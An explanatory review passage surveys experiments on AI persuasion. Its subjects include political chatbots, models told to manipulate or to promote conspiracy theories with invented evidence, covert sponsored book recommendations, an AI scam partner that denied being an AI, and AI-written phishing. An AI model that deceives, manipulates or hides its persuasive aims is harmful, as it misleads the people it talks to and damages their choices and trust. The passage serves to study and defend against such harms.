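The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best performer in each expert group won £1,000. During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their average effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

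The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Debaters took a minute and a half to type a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the researchers restricted speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects. They had also disabled copying and pasting and stopped the humans from typing while waiting for a reply, so a canvasser with a file of prepared answers might have done better. It's also unclear how the AI would do in a spoken conversation, where it couldn't deliver 294 words in a second.

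Few people can check 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, so it is doubtful whether this explanation describes rational persuasion. Whether participants felt that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The unrestricted AI therefore resembles the pension chatbot with its sixty statistics, except that some of the unrestricted AI's statistics were wrong.

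In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. However, participants had at most £1 at stake, and the canvassers were typing to strangers.

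Most of the effect on opinions later faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others.

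### The captive audience

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study for pay, and a voter at home can close the window. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the easy part and that getting their attention is much harder. The size of this problem is simple to work out:

extra signatures = people contacted × share who finish a chat × effect of the chat

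Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000 people and 2% of them, or 20 people, finish a conversation with its chatbot. If the conversation raises signing by 19.7 percentage points, as in the second petition experiment, the campaign gains 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.197, or about four signatures. If all 1,000 had finished the conversation, it would have gained 197. Even a chatbot that got all 20 to sign, when none would have otherwise, would add only 20 signatures. The campaign could gain about the same number with its existing chatbot if it got 10% of people to finish a conversation.

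Two per cent may be too high. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

Instead of advertising, a company that runs a popular chatbot could tell it to slip political arguments into everyday conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could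 come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income in the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The single open chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a hypothetical referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by one percentage point and the open chat by 21. They couldn't statistically distinguish the one-point shift from zero.

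Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested questions to the app. After that, 40% still never saw the subject mentioned. But even among people who received at least one persuasive message because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is also a weak form of persuasion. The relevant sentences came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People in the group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

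This is the best evidence for the captive-audience objection, and it makes the large effects from paid surveys hard to apply to everyday use. The test is imperfect because Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the assistant more openings than it would normally have. On the other hand, they deliberately kept the assistant's arguments restrained and didn't train the model to persuade, which a determined company might do.

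Defenders of the survey experiments can point out that participants in the *Science* study kept talking for seven turns when they could have left after two and still been paid. That shows some interest, but they had already set time aside for a study. A better reply is that the objection applies mainly to persuaders who have to find an audience. A shopper asking for a refund has already started the conversation and will probably stay until it is settled. Velez and colleagues found a similar difference. When they paid people to discuss social media, a comparable hidden instruction to present it favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the basic income campaign.

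### What a persuaded voter costs

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The experiments randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. These conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

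Chatbots have become more persuasive relative to advertisements as models have improved. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used two versions of Claude and 10,417 participants, the chatbot did about as well as videos by human advocates. In the 2026 study, newer models raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

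Chen and colleagues worked out the cost of persuasion from their 2025 results. Both the video and the chat raised support for the college policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. For advertising, they took a price of $50 per 1,000 views. They assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, where people pay less attention. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one person in every 2,000, so each persuaded voter costs $100. For the chatbot, they kept the full 5 points, or one person in 20, and multiplied the cost of getting someone to chat by 20:

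| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted, and the median guess was 14%. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also lost half of its effect outside the survey, its cost would double. These figures don't show which method is cheaper. The study also involved no actual voting, and a "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a policy on a survey a month later.

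Chatbots are also harder to scale up. The paid survey site had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbots could persuade about 5,500 voters there. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, if response rates held up and the chats worked as well as they did in the survey. Newer models would presumably be more persuasive per conversation, but their reach would still depend on how many people agreed to talk to them.

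### From a conversation to a society

In most of these experiments, a single chatbot argues for one side and nobody answers back, unlike in elections, markets and public debates. In a real campaign, both sides could use the same models, and their efforts might largely cancel out. They wouldn't largely cancel out if only one side could afford the best model, or if the company that owned it refused to let it argue for the other side.

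A chatbot's effect on voters also depends on what it replaces. A voter who spends ten minutes with an AI that gets a fifth of its facts wrong may be worse off than one who reads a careful newspaper, but better off than one who watches a misleading advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this point in their study of expert persuaders. Experiments that compare the chatbot with a neutral chat cannot settle whether it leaves voters better or worse off than what it replaces.

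Another gap is that most of the studies measured only one conversation, while people may talk to the same assistant every day for years. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion grew over eight weeks, but no comparable study has followed people through months of long, openly persuasive conversations.

Small effects could still decide a close election. If a chatbot reached a tenth of voters and moved one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, it would shift 0.1% of the vote and change the margin by 0.2 percentage points. To judge whether that is realistic, researchers need to measure how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting,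 and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for advice on how to vote.

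## Experiments on manipulative tactics, false claims and hidden advertising

The political experiments counted every change of mind, whether a sound argument or a false statistic had produced it. In other experiments, researchers told a model to frighten people, invent evidence or promote a product without admitting it. A model given a hidden aim but no special tactics often did about as well as one told to manipulate.

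### Telling a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments. These covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The team divided participants at random into three groups of about equal size:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
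- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics. The researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- **Cards:** participants talked to no AI and instead turned over cards that favoured one side.

In the American finance experiment, participants split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. After at least five exchanges with a model that favoured one of the funds, they split the money again. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their plan. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and use bonus money to support a civic organisation. In the health experiments, they could ask for a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The funds, organisations and supplements were all fictional, and participants were told so at the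 end in a debriefing with a video and a compulsory quiz.

To measure propensity, the team had a second language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against others, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, turning people against others, and appeals to guilt.

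The 8.8% is arguably the more worrying figure, because a company could give a chatbot a sales target without meaning it to manipulate anyone. It is a rate per reply, so if cues turned up independently, more than a third of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in fewer conversations. The figure may also be too high, because some policies are dangerous and a model used to detect appeals to fear may flag fair warnings about them.

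The team measured efficacy by counting two kinds of change in belief. Some people became surer of the side they already leaned towards, and others crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale to the side the model or cards favoured. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a reversal, but a move from 10 to 45 doesn't.

| Subject | AI compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
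|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups strengthened and reversed more beliefs and got more people to sign; no significant difference in donations | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both AI groups strengthened and reversed more beliefs and got more people to stake their bonus; no significant difference in requests for advice | Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs; otherwise no significant difference |
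| Health | Non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did; no significant difference in behaviour | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs |

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) points out that the AI was least effective on health. This doesn't show that people resist manipulation about their health, because the health cards it was compared with, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of its safety training.

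Results also differed by country on every measure, mostly because participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The team pooled the conditions for this comparison, so it doesn't show that AI manipulates Indian participants more easily. They may have been more willing to sign and pay regardless of who asked.

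Explicit steering produced more than three times as many replies with cues, yet it was seldom more effective than non-explicit steering. One possible reason is that the cues' effects offset each other. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations that turned them against others or made them doubt their surroundings. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. These are only correlations, however, because the model controlled when each cue appeared. It may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped.

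Another possible reason is that both models argued for one side and hid their goal, which may account for most of the effect. Selecting only true facts that favor one side isn't among the eight cues, so the pension chatbot with its sixty statistics could score zero. Training a model to avoid all eight cues would make it treat people better, but might not make it less persuasive.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

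A model arguing for something false might be at a disadvantage, because true claims usually have better evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A language model then argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A separate fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

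The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. It argued for the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points, while arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment. One participant started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

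Very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. Arguing for the theory more often left people thinking it might have some truth to it.

Participants in these two experiments rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and no more biased. Across all four experiments, however, the ratings favoured the model that argued against the theory, so they may have been different for newer models. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

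In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. False claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of those it made in support of a theory. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguing against a theory worked about as well as before. In 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it started presenting accurate facts. This partly explains the smaller rise in belief, but even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before. They call these results exploratory because they hadn't preregistered this experiment separately.

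The remaining effect shows how true statements can mislead. For example, a model could truthfully describe a secret government experiment from the 1950s to someone worried about aircraft trails. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find no errors, but the story would make a plot seem more likely without being evidence about the trails.

The fourth experiment tested four of the leading models of the time, again with permission to invent evidence.

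| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for such a theory when told to. The other three models complied, and the one that lied least had the largest effect. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to make things up gave it no advantage.

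The researchers also tested whether a correction could reverse the effect. They told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have lied, and then a fresh model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. It would be hard to design a better correction, since it came immediately and from a model that had the whole conversation and the first model's instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out that its claims were false.

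People's willingness to post about a theory changed differently from their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When the three models that complied promoted a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be chance. When models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as promoting it did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about spreading a doubtful claim than about believing it, perhaps to protect their reputations. The experiment measured only stated intentions, because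 the researchers thought it would be unethical to get people to publish conspiracy theories.

### A shopping assistant with a sponsor

An assistant can serve someone else's interest without making false claims. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the titles "sponsored" in their own records, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored title 20% of the time.

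| How participants chose a book | Picked a sponsored title | Average accuracy in naming promoted titles |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored titles first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

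Putting sponsored titles first made little difference; the chatbot's words had most of the effect. Five models from different developers gave similar results.

Few participants noticed any bias. Of those who talked to the chatbot that was simply told to persuade, 22.3% reported it. On average, 80% of the titles that those who reported bias named as promoted were in fact promoted. The accuracy figures in the table are low mainly because anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

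The labels and warning reduced the share of people who picked a sponsored title by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that a drop of about 12 points would also fit the data. Even with a drop that large, people would still pick sponsored titles far more often with the labelled chatbot than with the search engine. On the view that manipulation must be hidden, a clear label should make the assistant's selling open rather than manipulative, but people in this experiment picked sponsored titles nearly as often with the label as without it.

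Hiding the persuasion roughly halved its effect. Compared with the search engine, the chatbot added 38.8 percentage points when it persuaded freely and 18.3 when it also had to hide what it was doing. A sponsor worried about its reputation might accept the smaller effect, because the share of users who noticed any bias fell to 14.6%.

Participants could also exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, so there is no sign that persuasion left people with books they valued less. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the labelled group, where the sponsorship had been displayed throughout, and by only one point in the search group.

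### Advice that is bad for the user

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied hypothetical choices that could do more harm than being steered towards one novel instead of another. Their 233 participants considered financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three bad ones. The bad financial options included products that didn't exist and products that made the buyer dependent on them. The bad emotional options included self-blame and withdrawing from the problem.

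Each participant talked to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim of promoting a bad option, or one with the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, 42.3% of choices shifted to a bad option with the simple manipulative assistant and 41.5% with the one that had tactics, compared with 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with both manipulative assistants. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant there, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

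As in the DeepMind study, adding tactics to a hidden aim made little difference to what people chose. The tactics may have made the aim easier to spot. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful. With only about 40 people for each combination of assistant and type of problem, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest additional effect of the tactics on people's choices.

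### Experts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind of influence on 50 professional analysts who specialised in working out causes from data. Each used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice scheme was working, then recommended expanding or ending it.

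The analysts made four decisions that had no single right answer, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. Six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected a coin flip. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) adds that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, while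 only 15% mentioned the agent.

The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of recommendations, but always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's assigned preference about the recommendation itself had no statistically significant effect. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

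Following the agent may have been sensible. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Someone who knows that the agent makes fewer mistakes has some reason to accept its advice when both options are defensible. The analysts also had no farming experience, as Wright points out, so they may have had few views of their own about how to measure a harvest.

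The problem is more serious when many people use the same agent. If a hundred analysts accept its preference for yield per hectare, their reports will look like a hundred independent judgements. If few of the reports mention the agent, readers won't discover that the judgements share a source. The researchers suggest an agent present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own.

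### How much harm an experiment can allow

These experiments used different standards for a bad result, partly because ethics rules limit what researchers can do to people.

| Study | What the AI promoted | What counted as a bad result | Protection for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | An assigned side of a policy, investment or health choice | Moving towards that side | Invented products and organisations; debriefing |
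| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory, usually false | Believing it more | Warning about inaccurate information; immediate correction |
| Salvi and colleagues | Books chosen at random | Picking one of them | Disclosure and a second chance to take cash |
| Sabour and colleagues | An option designed to be bad | Switching to a bad option | Imaginary problems; screening; debriefing |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | A defensible option chosen at random | Following the agent | Fictional client |

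Only the conspiracy experiments and Sabour and colleagues' study measured results that would usually be bad for the person. In the book and expert studies, researchers chose at random what the AI promoted, so people who followed it did no worse on average. In DeepMind's finance experiments, moving towards the steady fund might even have been wise. Random assignment is good practice because it separates the AI's influence from the merits of the option, but it measures only how far a system can control a choice. The harm depends on who uses that control. A real sponsor doesn't choose at random, and may pay most to promote products that customers wouldn't otherwise buy.

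Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment. A DeepMind review committee chaired by independent academics supervised their work. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed the conspiracy experiments as exempt, although the experiments deliberately exposed people to false claims. King says DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

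Experiments that risk only mild harm can make an AI look more dangerous than it is. A person choosing a free book or an invented supplement has little reason to resist persuasion, and DeepMind stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. Someone investing real savings could search for the fund, ask a relative or wait a week. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

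The same precautions can also hide danger. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices, so the excluded people may well have been easier to manipulate. Costello and colleagues rightly corrected the false claims within minutes, so they couldn't test whether the false beliefs would have lasted a month. None of the studies let a chatbot build a relationship with someone over several weeks before asking for anything.

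Averages can also miss harm that is rare but severe. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* describes an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found signs that the AI had distorted a person's actions in about one conversation in 6,000. If serious harm were that rare, an experiment with 1,000 conversations would have about an 85% chance of containing no cases.

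## Scams and social engineering by chatbots

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving up money, information or access. In most of the experiments described so far, a chatbot had only minutes to change someone's mind, but a scammer may spend weeks befriending a target before asking for anything. Because it would be unethical to defraud people in an experiment, researchers have interviewed people who worked in scam operations and measured harmless substitutes for theft, such as installing an app or clicking a link.

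### Which stages an AI can take over

A conversational scam typically has three stages. The scammer contacts many people, builds trust with the few who reply, and then makes a request, as the fictional romance scammer did after several weeks.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court people by text and then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The insiders included 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 more senior people, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, spoke only to people who were out of danger,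 and took notes instead of recording.

In one scam operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. Gressel and colleagues apply this figure to such scams in general, although it comes from this one operation. The work consists almost entirely of text messages and follows detailed playbooks, so it suits a language model well. However, insiders said that senior specialists take over when it is time to ask for money, because a clumsy request can waste weeks of preparation.

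All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that scam workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. But Gressel and colleagues heard of no operation in which AI ran the whole trust stage, let alone a whole scam. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than using a model. That obstacle will shrink if models get cheaper or police raids make the compounds more expensive to run.

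### A week with two new friends

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could handle the trust stage alone, using volunteers from a university and its wider network. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp, believing that both were people. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that denied being an AI when asked. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

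The AI got 46% of participants to comply, or about ten people, while the human partners got 18%, or about four. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI, which one called "a very good listener", and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The sample was so small that the gap in compliance would have halved if two or three people had decided differently. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may have had more use for the first. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the human partners lacked a professional scammer's months of practice. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can win more trust than briefly trained amateurs. It doesn't show how many strangers would have answered a first message, because the participants had agreed to chat every day. Nor does it show how many would hand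 over their savings, which is a much bigger step than installing a free app.

Some participants suspected during the week that the AI wasn't human, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Hindsight bias, the explanation Gressel and colleagues give, makes people feel that they knew all along but doesn't help them choose correctly. More likely, participants had noticed real signs and saw no reason to act on them. If so, a well-timed suggestion that a new friend might be an AI could protect quite a lot of people, although the experiment didn't test one.

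A university ethics board approved the deception. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and banned links, pictures and calls. Software scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day and could have them stopped. At the end, the team told participants about the AI and offered to delete their data. The team attributed the ten withdrawals to lack of time or interest. It recorded no cases of distress, but one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The team had limited the study to seven days partly because a longer deception could have created stronger attachments.

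Gressel and colleagues also ran three widely used safety filters on 250 AI-written romance-baiting dialogues. The filters correctly identified none of them, because each message looked like ordinary friendly talk.

### Phishing trials that measured clicks

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or giving up a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. It usually takes a single email, so researchers can test it on far more people than a scam that builds a friendship over a week.

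*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that is still widely quoted. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, with a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and explained the real purpose afterwards. For one group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an individual email. About 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for an email by human experts. The share was 56% when a person helped the AI, and 12% for a piece of ordinary spam that the team had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.

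Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% could be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each of its emails, so the tie doesn't show that AI matches an expert who researches every target. The trial appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), so the figures look newer than they are.

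*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails tailored by AI with emails tailored by a person. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its regular phishing training. For the AI-tailored emails, models running on the researchers' own computers summarised what a web search revealed about each recipient and then wrote the message. For another 100 people, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email.

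| Email | Recipients | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by an expert | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of tailoring by AI when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none, and the two groups of staff may differ in other ways. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. Averaged across the published subgroups, about 7% of them clicked on the AI's generic email and about 5% on the human-written one. On that fairer comparison, tailoring multiplied clicks by between one and a half and two.

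The AI's emails worked least well on people with the most public information. Around 12% of people with little or moderate public information clicked, compared with about half that rate among those with the most. The emails to people with the most information reused slightly less of what the AI had found. People with a large public profile may also be more used to strangers writing to them.

The expert's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, but they took much more work. The expert spent 11 hours and 40 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about half an hour per click. Czybik and colleagues estimated that the AI's emails cost $150, and they got 330 clicks, or about 45 cents per click. A criminal can therefore do better with the AI's emails if there are enough people to send them to. Newer or larger models might also narrow the gap, since the researchers deliberately used modest ones.

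A briefing about the coming exercise had told staff to delete suspicious emails, which probably reduced clicks. But the university had also set its spam filter to let all the emails through, which raised the click rate because more of them arrived than a real attacker could expect. Results were quite different in a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients, which Czybik and colleagues cite. Generic AI-written emails in that trial got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. A click rate therefore means little without a comparison group from the same workplace. A click also doesn't always lead to theft, because the person may close the page without typing a password.

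### Phishing studies that asked for impressions

In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers supplied details of their own jobs, which GPT-4o used to write phishing emails. The emails used four different amounts of this information, from the workplace alone to the workplace plus the person's name, job title and duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. The researchers asked what participants thought of the emails, which the participants knew were simulated phishing.

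Each step up made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%, so three steps roughly doubled the odds. The participants' explanations help explain why extra detail sometimes fails. A correct reference to someone's routine made an email more believable, but a wrong detail or a request through an unusual channel made it look fake. An AI with more information about a person also has more chances to get something wrong, which might partly explain why Czybik and colleagues' best-documented targets clicked least.

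Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails based on public social media posts than of real phishing samples, and rated the AI-written emails higher. Real phishing is an easy standard to beat, though, because criminals send much of it in bulk with little care.

These studies can't estimate how many people would fall for an email, because survey participants are looking for signs of fraud and people reading dozens of work emails usually aren't. But the studies do let researchers test very personal deceptions without using them on anyone. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because real emails naming coworkers and projects could have harmed the participants and their workplaces.

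### Drawing out secrets

Many frauds depend on getting information from victims before taking their money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI systems extract information using social deduction games, in which players try to discover what others are hiding. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the Institute's research, Gausen (2025) reported results from 16,000 people who had an incentive to keep information from their partner if the partner was an AI. Gausen called the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting it.

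The talk gave no win rates, so the size of the AI's lead is unclear. It is also unclear whether the models won by asking clever questions or just by passing as people, since participants had a reason to stay quiet only with an AI. Participants also had much less to lose by revealing a secret in a game than they would by revealing a bank password.

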